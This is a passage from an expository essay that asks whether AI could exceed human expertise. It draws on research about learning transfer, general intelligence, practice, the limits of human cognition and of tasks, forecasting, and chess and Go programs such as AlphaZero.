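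A medical diagnosis is harder to explain this way. In a 20-year follow-up published in 2026, Norma Coe and colleagues found that people who had speed training and later refresher sessions were about 25% less likely to be diagnosed with dementia than the control group. Speed training without refreshers had no clear benefit, and neither did memory or reasoning training. Only people who had completed most of the original sessions could get refreshers, so they may have been healthier or more determined to begin with. Gobet and Sala had earlier concluded that ACTIVE provided no compelling evidence of far transfer. The dementia result is a reason to be less sure that the training's benefits are narrow, but avoiding an illness is different from becoming good at a new field.

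The psychologist Richard Nisbett and colleagues had more success by teaching general rules instead of trying to strengthen the mind. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) telephoned students on a statistics course and pretended to be conducting a survey about sport. They asked, for example, why baseball's best new player usually does worse the following year. Chance is part of the answer, because the best newcomer has probably been lucky as well as good and is unlikely to be as lucky again. Students called at the end of the course were more likely to mention chance than those called at the start, which suggests that they used what they had learned without anyone telling them to.

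Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) found that the effect of graduate study on people's reasoning depends on the subject. Over two years, psychology students' scores on statistical reasoning about everyday problems rose by about 70%. Medical students improved less, and law and chemistry students hardly improved. Psychologists and doctors constantly have to reason about uncertain evidence, while chemists can often rely on one sample of a pure substance behaving like another. The students chose their own subjects, but that alone would not explain why some groups improved so much more than others.

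These results fit the theory of identical elements if a statistical rule can count as an element. They are still far transfer by most definitions, because a course on probability shares little visible content with a conversation about baseball. People may therefore be able to apply an idea in very different fields if they learn it in a general form and often meet situations where it is useful.

Reading is useful in even more situations. *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement* (Gilbert and Kim, 2026) analysed a trial that randomly assigned 30 American schools either to a three-year programme that taught children to read about science and social studies or to a control group that received only the final year. The programme improved children's reading by 0.13 standard deviations and, a year after it ended, their mathematics by 0.14.

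Better reading accounted for about half of the gain in mathematics. This share is less certain than the gain itself because the researchers could not assign children to a level of reading ability. The mathematics test consisted mostly of word problems, such as one about how many cartons of milk a cafeteria manager ordered. A child who misreads the question will probably get it wrong, however good they are at subtraction. The test therefore depends on reading, as almost every other school subject does, and the programme might have raised scores less on a page of plain sums.

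Years of schooling seem to have broader effects. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob's *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. Clever people tend to stay in school longer, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of education. To avoid this, the paper used studies of three kinds. Some compared people who had the same test scores as children but left school at different ages. Some looked at what happened when governments made everyone stay longer. Others compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school.

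An extra year of education raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points (roughly 0.07 to 0.33 standard deviations), depending on the research method. This is good evidence that education improves performance on tests that schools do not directly teach. It is less clear that education makes pupils more intelligent in general, because they might be learning many separate skills that IQ tests use, such as vocabulary and spotting patterns.

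Sala and colleagues see schooling as another reason to doubt brain training, since a few weeks of games are unlikely to achieve much if whole years of school have only a modest effect. But a modest yearly effect could matter if it builds up, and no experiment has randomly assigned people to ten years of chess or ten years of varied study. The evidence that skills do not transfer far is therefore strong for short courses of narrow training but much weaker for long, varied education. That kind of education is arguably the closer comparison for an AI model trained on text from nearly every field.

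## If transfer is weak, why are some people good at many things?

Some people pick up languages easily, are quick with figures and also win at board games. People who score well on vocabulary tests also tend to score well on tests of arithmetic, memory and visual puzzles. Yet in training experiments, practising one mental ability does little to improve the others. Both findings can hold because learning quickly is different from reusing what one has already learned.

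The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that scores on mental tests all correlate positively with one another. According to *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"* (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022), he proposed in 1927 that this happens because people differ in a general intelligence that affects their performance on every test. Whether or not he was right about the cause, statisticians can calculate a *general factor*, or *g*, which summarises what a set of test scores have in common. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021), *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. It also helps to predict school results, job performance, income and health.

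### One general factor and two tests

In the simplest model, a person's score on test *i* is

score*ᵢ* = loading*ᵢ* × *g* + specific part*ᵢ*.

The *loading* is how strongly the test depends on *g*. The specific part is everything else that affects the score, such as practice at that kind of question. We can measure *g* and the scores in standard deviations above or below the average.

Suppose a vocabulary test and a puzzle test both have a loading of 0.7 on *g*. Someone 1 standard deviation above average in *g* will then typically score 0.7 standard deviations above average on each test. The specific parts are unrelated, so the tests correlate only because of *g*, and their correlation is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

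Now suppose everyone takes a vocabulary course that raises only the specific part of their vocabulary score, by 0.5. Their vocabulary scores rise by 0.5 and their puzzle scores stay the same. The correlation is still 0.49, because adding the same amount to everyone's vocabulary score leaves the differences between people unchanged. If the course had raised *g* by 0.5 instead, both scores would have risen by 0.35.

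Schooling may work like the vocabulary course. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) analysed data on people followed from childhood to old age and controlled for their childhood intelligence. People with more education did better on particular parts of an IQ test, but the pattern did not suggest that education had raised *g*.

### Learning quickly without transfer

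The same reasoning applies to whole fields. Suppose one person needs 1,000 hours to become competent in any new field, another needs 2,000, and nothing either learns in one field helps with the next. After 10,000 hours, the first is competent in ten fields and the second in five. In a large group of people who differed like this, those who were good at one thing would tend to be good at others, even though no skill had transferred.

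This matters for the argument against general superintelligence, because weak transfer does not limit how quickly a learner can master each field. A learner that needed ten hours per field could learn 500 unrelated fields in 5,000 hours, or about seven months without a break.

We cannot infer from the general factor whether such a learner is possible, because the factor describes differences between people. If everyone had the same *g*, the tests in the example would no longer correlate, but people could still learn chess, law and surgery. A large general factor also does not prove that the brain has a single "intelligence module", as van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*.

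### Why do the scores correlate?

Psychologists still disagree about the cause of the correlations, and their answers have different implications for raising people's general ability.

If Spearman was right that *g* is a real property of people, then raising general ability means changing that property, and training particular skills would not be enough. But after a century of research, psychologists have not agreed on what the property is. Suggestions include how fast the brain processes information, working memory capacity and the functioning of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy.

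Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that there is no general ability. He thought that the mind has a very large number of small components, which he called "bonds", and that each test uses a sample of them. Tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose a vocabulary test and a puzzle test each use 100 equally important bonds and have 49 in common. If people's strengths in different bonds are unrelated, the correlation between the tests will be 0.49, as in the example with *g*. A course that strengthens only the 51 vocabulary bonds that the puzzle test doesn't use will have no effect on puzzle scores.

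Thomson never said what the bonds were, but Conway and Kovacs's more recent version, *process overlap theory*, is more specific. Many tests require people to keep a goal in mind and ignore distractions, while fewer require them to picture shapes or find words. Strength in one of these areas cannot make up for weakness in another, so someone excellent at picturing shapes will still get a puzzle wrong if they lose track of the instructions. On this view, raising general ability would mean improving many separate processes, or at least those used in the most tasks.

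Critics of Thomson's approach object that some very narrow tests are closely related to *g*, although the approach implies that such tests use few bonds. They also say that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and leaves the rest intact. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure that the evidence for these criticisms is reliable.

They favour a third explanation, *mutualism*, in which abilities help each other grow. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary can understand more explanations, which helps with reasoning, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. In their model, which they adapted from the study of animal populations, each ability grows until

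ability = its own limit + help from the other abilities.

The limits depend on genes and environment and are unrelated across abilities, but the abilities still end up correlated. With ten abilities, the correlations reach about 0.5 even if each ability boosts each of the others by only 7.5% of its own level.

In this example, someone who improves one ability by 1 standard deviation by raising its limit will eventually gain about 0.2 on each of the others. Most training experiments would miss a gain this small. In Sala and Gobet's meta-analysis, working-memory training improved children's performance on similar memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations in studies with active control groups. An improvement of that size would add only about 0.08 to each of the other abilities, and only after they had time to grow. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against large general benefits,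 but they do not rule out mutualism.

*Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* cites evidence that vocabulary growth improves children's performance on visual reasoning puzzles, and vice versa. One objection to mutualism is that the general factor seems stable from about age three, when abilities have had little time to strengthen each other. Van der Maas and Kan reply that the objection rests on a mistaken premise.

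The correlations alone cannot settle the dispute. Van der Maas and colleagues showed that a mutualism model with equally strong links produces exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. They suspect all three explanations are partly right.

Attempts to raise intelligence can also be interpreted in more than one way. Early programmes for disadvantaged American children raised IQ by up to 7 or 8 points, but only 1 or 2 points remained three years later, according to *Changing priorities in the development of cognitive competence and school learning*. The gains may have faded because general intelligence is fixed and the children had only learned how to take tests. Mutualism could also explain the fading, because a temporary boost disappears if the child's limits and the links between abilities stay the same. Children who return to a poor environment may lose what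 they gained in a better one.

*We Can Boost IQ* gives a more optimistic account of an experiment by the psychologist Radivoy Kvashchev, who trained students in creative problem-solving. Across 28 tests, the training had about the same effect on reasoning with unfamiliar problems as on acquired knowledge. We would expect such a broad gain whether the training raised *g* or strengthened many processes that the tests share.

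### How much does general ability matter for expertise?

If general ability helps people learn, the best performers in a field should tend to have more of it. But in 2007 K. Anders Ericsson, who studied the runner with the extraordinary memory for digits, wrote with two co-authors that IQ does not correlate with expert performance in fields such as chess, music, sports and medicine.

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* by combining 19 studies of 1,779 people. Chess skill had an average correlation of 0.24 with four kinds of ability: reasoning, knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. If chess ratings have a standard deviation of 200 points, a player who is 1 standard deviation above an opponent in one of these abilities should be rated about 50 points higher on average, which is enough to expect 57% of the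 points between them. This is a real advantage, but each ability accounts for only about 6% of the differences in skill, so most of the differences must come from something else.

The correlation with overall IQ averaged only 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. But there were only six results, and one group of elite young players had a strong negative correlation. Without that group, the average was 0.24 again.

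Reasoning ability mattered more among young players (0.32) than adults (0.11), and more among unranked players (0.32) than ranked ones (0.14). Ericsson would expect this, because experts can use what they know about chess in place of general reasoning. But we cannot separate the effects of age and skill in these studies, since all the adults had rankings and most of the young players did not. The studies also measured chess skill differently, using ratings for ranked players and, in nearly every case, a chess test for unranked ones.

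Ranked players are also more alike than chess players in general, which makes any correlation harder to see. Height is a great advantage in basketball, but among professionals it may hardly predict who scores most, because nearly all of them are tall. Kell and Wai argue in *Right-Tail Range Restriction* that this problem particularly affects research on experts. In the chess studies that measured IQ, the players averaged about 120, compared with 100 for the general population.

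In many jobs, experience does not seem to replace general ability. Burgoyne and colleagues cite research in which general ability predicted job performance at least as well among experienced workers as among less experienced ones. They suggest that knowledge can replace general ability to a greater extent in chess than in activities where the situation keeps changing, such as sight-reading music.

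Studying children before they become experts avoids some of these problems. The psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow have helped run the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed thousands of Americans who did exceptionally well on a university entrance test at about the age of 12. Even within the most able 1%, those with the highest mathematics scores were more likely than those with the lowest to earn doctorates and patents. Many participants built careers outside mathematics, including in law and medicine. This suggests their ability was useful in many fields, although they may also have had more encouragement and better schools.

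### Do the best performers start with several disciplines?

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) found that time spent on a second discipline was associated with becoming one of the best in the world at the first. If skills hardly transfer, that time should have been wasted. They reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous composers. They mainly compared the very best with people just below them, such as Nobel laureates with scientists who had won national awards.

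The very best performers in sport, science and music had practised more disciplines, by 0.51, 0.58 and 0.39 standard deviations respectively. World-class athletes had played an average of two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence, and had practised their main sport less than national-class athletes had. Among 911 operas by 59 composers, an opera tended to be more successful if its composer had written more works of all kinds, but less successful if the composer had written more operas in the same genre.

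The very best had also improved more slowly at first. Chess players who reached the world's top three were rated 48 points higher at their peak than those who ranked fourth to tenth, but at age 14 they had been rated 62 points lower. This comparison includes only 24 players.

Güllich and colleagues also found that nearly 90% of outstanding juniors and outstanding adults were different people, meaning that nearly 90% of everyone in either group belonged to only one. In sport, 18% of international-level juniors later competed at that level as adults, and 28% of international-level adults had done so as juniors, so about 12% of the combined group belonged to both.

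This measure can make early ability look less important than it is. Güllich and colleagues used data from the study of gifted children and from a much larger population, and found that 99% of the top 1% in childhood ability and the top 5% of earners were different people. But the second group is five times as large as the first, so at least 80% would be different people even if every gifted child became a top earner. An overlap of 1% is about what chance would produce, though, so these figures offer little evidence that gifted children become rich. Pay is also a poor measure of expertise, since a leading mathematician may earn less than an ordinary banker.

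Early success in sport is a much better sign of adult success. The odds of competing internationally as an adult are about 49 times as high for athletes who did so as juniors as for those who didn't. Most adult champions didn't compete internationally as juniors, but only because more than 99% of young athletes don't.

The finding about early specialisation may also result from studying only people who succeeded. Suppose that 1,000 children specialise early and 10,000 do not. In each group, 100 reach at least national level, and 10 of the early specialists and 20 of the others become world class. Among the athletes who reach national level, those who did not specialise early are twice as likely to be world class. But among all the children, 1% of the early specialists become world class, compared with 0.2% of the others. Those who succeeded without specialising early may have been unusually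 talented.

Michel Nivard, quoted in the Danish blog Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), makes this objection, arguing that early performance helps in the population as a whole and seems harmful only because the researchers looked at elites. Alex Dimakis makes a similar point in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of statistical fallacies*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Gelman later added that it had been unfair to "slam" the paper for presenting interesting data, but he still doubted that it had revealed universal principles.

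Güllich and colleagues reply that statistical artefacts would not explain why the same factors have opposite effects on junior and adult success. They are right that studying a narrow range of people often just weakens a relationship. But *Studying the Best Can Mislead* uses simulations and data from chess and athletics to show that selection can also reverse a relationship, as in the example above, because people can reach the top in more than one way. Evidence from a wider range of chess players also favours an early start. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a study in which 24% of players who began by age 12 reached international level, compared with 2% of those who began later.

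The review cannot show that variety made the future champions better, because no one assigned them to practise one discipline or several. Even if variety did help, transfer might not be the reason. Güllich and colleagues suggest that children who try several disciplines are more likely to find one that suits them, and less likely to burn out or get injured. They also suggest that varied practice makes people better at learning, which would be a form of far transfer. Researchers could test this last idea by checking whether people with varied early training learn a completely unfamiliar task faster, since neither a better choice of discipline nor fewer injuries would explain that.

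## Which human limits would a machine share?

A machine would share most of the limits that come from a task, but few of those that come from having a human brain and lifespan. A surgeon who has done 5,000 operations might get better by doing another 50,000, but nobody lives long enough to do that many. A machine testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years, however, would have to wait ten years for the full result, just as a person would. The argument from human expertise depends on AI systems levelling off as people do, so it matters which of these limits holds experts back.

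### How much does practice help?

People usually improve quickly at a new task and then more slowly. In 1981 the psychologists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued that the time a task takes follows a *power law of practice*:

time on attempt *N* = time on first attempt × *N*^(−*b*),

where *b* measures how fast the person improves. If *b* is 0.32, each doubling of practice cuts the time by about 20%. Someone who needs 100 seconds on the first attempt needs 80 on the second, 64 on the fourth and about 11 on the 1,024th. To become another 20% faster, they have to make 1,024 more attempts.

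If improvement follows a power law, practice never quite stops helping. On an exponential curve, each attempt closes the same share of the remaining gap, so people get close to a floor and stay there. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* explains that averaging many people's exponential curves can produce a power law, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Refining the Law of Practice* compared possible curves and found that an exponential curve with a slow start fit best in a clear majority of types of experiment. People may therefore reach a real floor on many simple tasks, though that floor may only reflect how fast their fingers can move.

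Computers can have diminishing returns too. In the program that Gobet and Simon used to simulate chess memory, each further improvement took twice as many patterns as the one before. But a computer can often manage many more doublings than a person can.

Practice also has to be the right kind. In 1993 K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues used the term *deliberate practice* for activities designed to improve performance, such as repeating a difficult passage on the violin. They asked violin students in Berlin how much they had practised. By age 20, the best had averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. The psychologists concluded that differences in practice largely explain differences in skill, and popular writers turned the top figure into a "10,000-hour rule".

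Later studies found a weaker relationship between practice and performance. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies of 11,135 people and found that practice explained 12% of the differences in performance. The share was 26% in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. The paper also cites a study of master-level chess players whose practice ranged from about 3,000 to more than 23,000 hours.

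The figure for professions is weak evidence because it comes from only 321 people. *Reproducibility in Psychological Science* points out that these "professionals" included insurance sales agents and soccer officials. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and a colleague argued that the meta-analysis had defined deliberate practice too loosely. When they kept only the studies that met a stricter definition, practice explained over 50% of the differences after a correction for measurement error, according to *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*.

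The original violin result has not replicated well. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with 39 students in Cleveland, using interviewers who did not know how good each student was. By age 18, the best violinists had practised alone for about 8,200 hours, the good ones for 9,800 and the less accomplished for 4,600. The difference between the best and the good could easily be due to chance, and the overall link between practice and skill was about half as strong as in 1993.

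These percentages describe how much practice explains the differences between people, not how much practice helps. If every violinist practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences in their skill, although none of them could play without it. A low percentage therefore doesn't show that a learner who practised a hundred times as much would gain little.

The meta-analysis is more useful for showing where practice matters. Practice explained 24% of the differences in performance in very predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Perhaps each emergency is too unlike the last for practice to help much, in which case the limit would come from the task.

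### Limits of the learner

*Artificial Stupidity* cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that most people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Experts partly get around this limit by grouping items into chunks, but they need years to learn the chunks. Designers can give a computer more memory, and a language model can work with the text of a whole book at once, though it may still overlook details.

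People also think and act slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 20 bits are enough to pick out one thing from about a million.

The simplest example is a fast typist at 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Each character could be any of dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that a typical character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Differences that do not matter to the task, such as how hard the typist hits a key, do not count.

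Slow fingers explain at most part of why people process information slowly, because people are also slow at taking it in. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so this person took in about 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. A memory champion who memorised 1,467 ones and zeros in five minutes took in about 5 bits per second.

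The figure of 10 bits per second is a rough average. Zheng and Meister list rates of 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects. For speech, they give 13 for a comfortable presentation in English and 39 from a study of 17 languages. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated only 3 to 4 bits per second for the mental control that selects what to think about.

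The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to walk or recover from a stumble, and including them would give a vastly higher rate. For conscious tasks, Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight".

A lot of thought can go into each action even when the rate is low. A chess player with 32 legal moves conveys only 5 bits by choosing one, whether the move is brilliant or terrible. The rate is a better guide to how much people can take in and pass on. Someone who managed 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day would process about 2 gigabytes in 80 years, which would fit on a DVD.

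People are slow to pass on skills. A retiring surgeon can talk to a trainee and demonstrate operations, but cannot copy 30 years of experience into the trainee's brain. A developer who has trained one AI model to do something can make a thousand copies that do it equally well. A machine would therefore have to learn each occupation only once, rather than again in every generation as people do.

People also age and die. A computer program does not lose its memory with age, although its knowledge can go out of date.

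### A lifetime of chess

A human lifespan limits how much chess a person can play. A professional who played ten games every day for 50 years would play 182,500 games, which is almost certainly more than any real professional has played seriously. DeepMind reported that its program AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself while learning chess, or about 240 times as many.

A factor of 240 is nearly eight doublings. In the earlier power-law example, eight more doublings would cut the time a task takes by about 83%. We can't assume that chess skill follows the same curve, but the example shows that even strongly diminishing returns allow large gains if a learner can practise enough.

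People become excellent at chess with far fewer games than the 44 million AlphaZero needed. That advantage matters in the many fields where nobody could supply so many attempts.

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist Tom Griffiths argues that human intelligence is the way it is because people have limited time, limited computation and limited communication. A human life contains less than a million hours of experience, so people have to learn from few examples. They cannot compute very much, so they break problems into parts. They cannot copy what is in each other's brains, so they rely on language and teaching to build up knowledge over generations.

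AI developers are under less pressure to solve these problems because they can often use more data or computing power instead. If human limits produced human strengths, a machine without those limits may also lack some of the strengths. It could be far better than people at tasks where experience is plentiful, but worse at tasks where there are only a few examples to learn from.

### Limits of the task

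Some tasks are hard to learn however good the learner is. James Shanteau's comparison of professions, which Sotala reproduces in full, lists 12 in which experts perform well, including livestock judges, test pilots, astronauts, astronomers and grain inspectors. It lists another 12 in which experts perform badly, including psychiatrists, astrologers, court judges, intelligence analysts and people who select staff.

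The professions on the good list, such as weather forecasting, generally involve similar cases, quick feedback and objectively measurable results. An intelligence analyst may get a different kind of problem each time and never learn the right answer.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar conclusion in 2009, although they came from rival traditions. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Klein for studying experts who make good decisions quickly. One of Klein's cases was a firefighter who sensed that something was wrong and ordered a crew out of a house just before the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement, and the firefighter later realised that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire.

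Kahneman and Klein agreed that we can trust an expert's intuition only under two conditions:

- There are stable relationships between things the expert can observe and what happens next.
- The expert has had long practice with quick and clear feedback, and so a chance to learn those relationships.

They thought that medicine and firefighting meet the first condition fairly well, while predicting the price of a single share or political events far in the future hardly meets it. Poker meets it even though luck matters a lot, because good play improves a player's chances.

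The first condition limits machines as well as people. If nothing observable today is related to next year's share price, no amount of intelligence will help predict it. But some real relationships may be too weak for one person to notice.

Suppose a parole officer follows 3,000 released prisoners over a career, and half of them have a trait that raises the risk of reoffending from 30% to 33%. With 1,500 people in each group, chance typically changes the difference between their reoffending rates by about 1.7 percentage points, so the officer could easily miss a real difference of 3 points, even with perfect records. With a million prisoners, chance would change the difference by only about 0.1 points, and a program with all the records would easily find the trait's effect.

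The second condition is therefore partly a limit of the learner. A program can collect feedback from thousands of people's careers, but only if someone recorded what happened. For example, even complete records of released prisoners will not show how those who stayed in prison would have behaved.

Slow experiments limit machines too. Gautam Mukunda argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg column, that AI has changed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because these fields have plenty of data, rapid feedback and clear answers. Curing cancer requires experiments on living things, which can take years to respond. Mukunda accepts that intelligence might improve scientists' "hit rate" but says it cannot remove the wait.

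Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, four of thinking and six of waiting for trials. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the drug would still take six years, so development would be only about 1.7 times as fast. This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, the principle that the part of a process nobody speeds up limits how fast the whole can become.

However, a higher success rate also shortens the wait. If one drug in ten works and scientists test them one after another, they need ten trials on average to find one that works. If AI helped them choose so well that one in two worked, they would need two. Each trial would take as long as before, but patients would get a working drug in a fifth of the time.

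### Does it get harder to discover things?

In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones described a *burden of knowledge*, meaning that as a field grows, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it. Jones found that American inventors were making their first invention at an older age, and that they had become more specialised and more likely to work in teams. Such a burden would be a reason for human experts to stay in one domain even if skills transferred well.

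Mukunda uses a similar idea to argue that the power of AI is unlikely to keep climbing, because people apply intelligence first where feedback is fastest, which leaves the problems where intelligence is worth less. One piece of evidence is that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Another is the physicist Paul Dirac's 1975 remark that second-rate physicists could do first-rate work in the early days of quantum mechanics, whereas by then first-rate ones struggled to do second-rate work.

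Such a slowdown has two possible explanations. Researchers may have more to learn before they can contribute to their field, or earlier researchers may have made the easy discoveries, leaving harder ones. The chip figures fit both explanations. A machine would largely avoid the first problem, because developers could train it once and then copy it, but it would still face the second.

Mathematics suggests that much of the slowdown in research comes from human limits. New mathematicians have centuries of work to catch up on, and the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, had gone unsolved since the 1930s. Mukunda notes that OpenAI has announced that its models solved it in 88 hours. This is weaker evidence about medicine, because pure mathematics doesn't involve waiting for experiments. Still, it is hard to argue from a slowdown among human researchers that machines must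 slow down at the same point.

Progress can also continue while discoveries get harder, if the number of researchers grows quickly enough. Chip density kept doubling because the industry kept adding researchers, and copying an AI researcher is much easier than training a human one. Mukunda mentions a model from the research group Forethought that assumes diminishing returns and still gives a roughly 60% chance that fully automated AI research would produce three years of progress in one.

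### Could a machine predict much better than people?

Sotala's case for superhuman AI starts from the idea that expertise is a form of prediction. An expert looks at a situation and knows which action will work. Some writers object that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. For example, a small error in measuring today's weather grows into a large one in next week's forecast. If such errors doubled every day, measurements twice as accurate would extend a useful forecast by only one day, and extending it by ten days would take measurements about 1,000 times as accurate.

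Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. Experts predict by recognising familiar patterns and imagining how events might unfold, and AI systems could do both. To make the argument harder to dismiss, Sotala assumes only that an AI would understand the world roughly as a human expert does. The AI could still have an advantage by considering more possibilities.

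Sotala's main evidence is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a contest in forecasting world events. Its best participants, called "superforecasters", predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. For most questions, they had no special knowledge of the subject. One was asked whether tests on the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium, a radioactive poison. The forecaster read about how long polonium lasts in a body, then listed the ways it could have got there and researched each one. Sotala suggests that an AI could investigate all such possibilities at once and combine the results.

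This is good evidence that most people are well below the limit of prediction, but it does not show how much better than the best people a forecaster could be. On the contest's questions, there may have been little room to improve. In the second year, the superforecasters had an average error score of 0.07, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A well-calibrated forecaster who was 96% sure of every answer would get about the same score.

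A machine may have more room to improve on human forecasts of more distant events. Sotala cites evidence that accuracy falls towards chance for political events three to five years away, but we don't know how much of that is due to forecasters' limitations and how much to the events being unpredictable. A machine could improve only on the forecasters' limitations.

The superforecasters are also evidence against the claim that skill is confined to one domain. They made good predictions about North Korean missiles and Greece's membership of the EU without being experts on either, so a general method and some research can replace part of an expert's knowledge. An AI that could do the research much faster might need less specialised training than a person.

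But making something takes more than good predictions. An AI might design something in an afternoon and still have to wait years for a factory. Mukunda points out that Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project. About 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

| Limit | Would a machine share it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
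| Diminishing returns to practice | Often | Each gain takes more practice than the last, but a machine can practise far more |
| Small working memory | No | Designers can add memory |
| Slow thought and action | No | Computers can take in and produce information much faster than people |
| Ageing and a single lifetime | No | A program can get the equivalent of hundreds of careers of practice |
| Slow communication and no copying of skills | No | Developers can copy a trained model |
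| Having to catch up with existing knowledge | Mostly not | A model can learn it once, and its copies start from there |
| Unpredictable outcomes | Yes | No learner can find a pattern that does not exist, though more data can reveal weak ones |
| Missing feedback | Partly | A program can combine many people's records, but not use results that nobody recorded |
| Slow experiments and construction | Mostly | Trials and factories take time, though better choices can reduce the number of trials |
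| Easy discoveries already made | Yes | The remaining ones are harder for any researcher, though more researchers can make up for this |

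## How far above people have game-playing programs gone?

The best chess and Go programs now play so much better than people that nobody expects a human champion to win an even match against them. Games are a good place to measure this gap, partly because researchers know what perfect play looks like in a few of them.

### From Deep Blue to AlphaGo

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It relied mainly on *search*, working through possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, and so on. In Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee describes a very simple search program that his team wrote as students. It listed every possible sequence of four moves and scored the final positions by adding up the values of the pieces, such as 9 points for a queen and 5 for a rook. It then worked backwards, assuming that each side would always choose its best move. Deep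 Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with much subtler rules that people had written.

This approach worked badly in Go, where players have far more moves to choose from and counting stones reveals little about who is winning. AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, learned to judge positions first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. A later version beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie by three games to none.

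### How AlphaZero works

DeepMind then trained a program without human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which began with the rules of a game and random moves.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network gives each legal move in a position a probability, based on how promising the move looks, and estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The search uses these numbers to decide which lines of play to explore. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has not yet explored much.

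Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of only 5%. The search tries the sacrifice a few times, reaches good positions and keeps returning to it, until 60% of the lines it has explored begin with that move. Training then adjusts the network to give the sacrifice a probability closer to 60% next time. Later searches start from better probabilities, so they can find still better moves.

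The network also learns from who won. After each game against itself, training changes the network to reduce

error = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *πₐ* log *pₐ*.

Here *z* is the actual result and *v* is the network's estimate of it. For each move *a*, *πₐ* is the share of the search spent on that move and *pₐ* is the network's probability for it. The full formula has another term, which keeps the numbers inside the network small. If the network's estimate was 0.2 and the player won, the first part of the error is 0.8² = 0.64. With an estimate of 0.9, it would be only 0.01. The second part is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search shares.

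AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips producing games at the same time. A single chip would have needed more than two years.

In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. That 64% score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. The two programs ran on different hardware, and Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, so a fairer match might have been closer. AlphaZero also beat the shogi (Japanese chess) program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and an earlier DeepMind program at Go by 60 games to 40. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

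AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero won because it was better at choosing which positions to examine, much as de Groot's chess masters were.

### The gap between Stockfish and Magnus Carlsen

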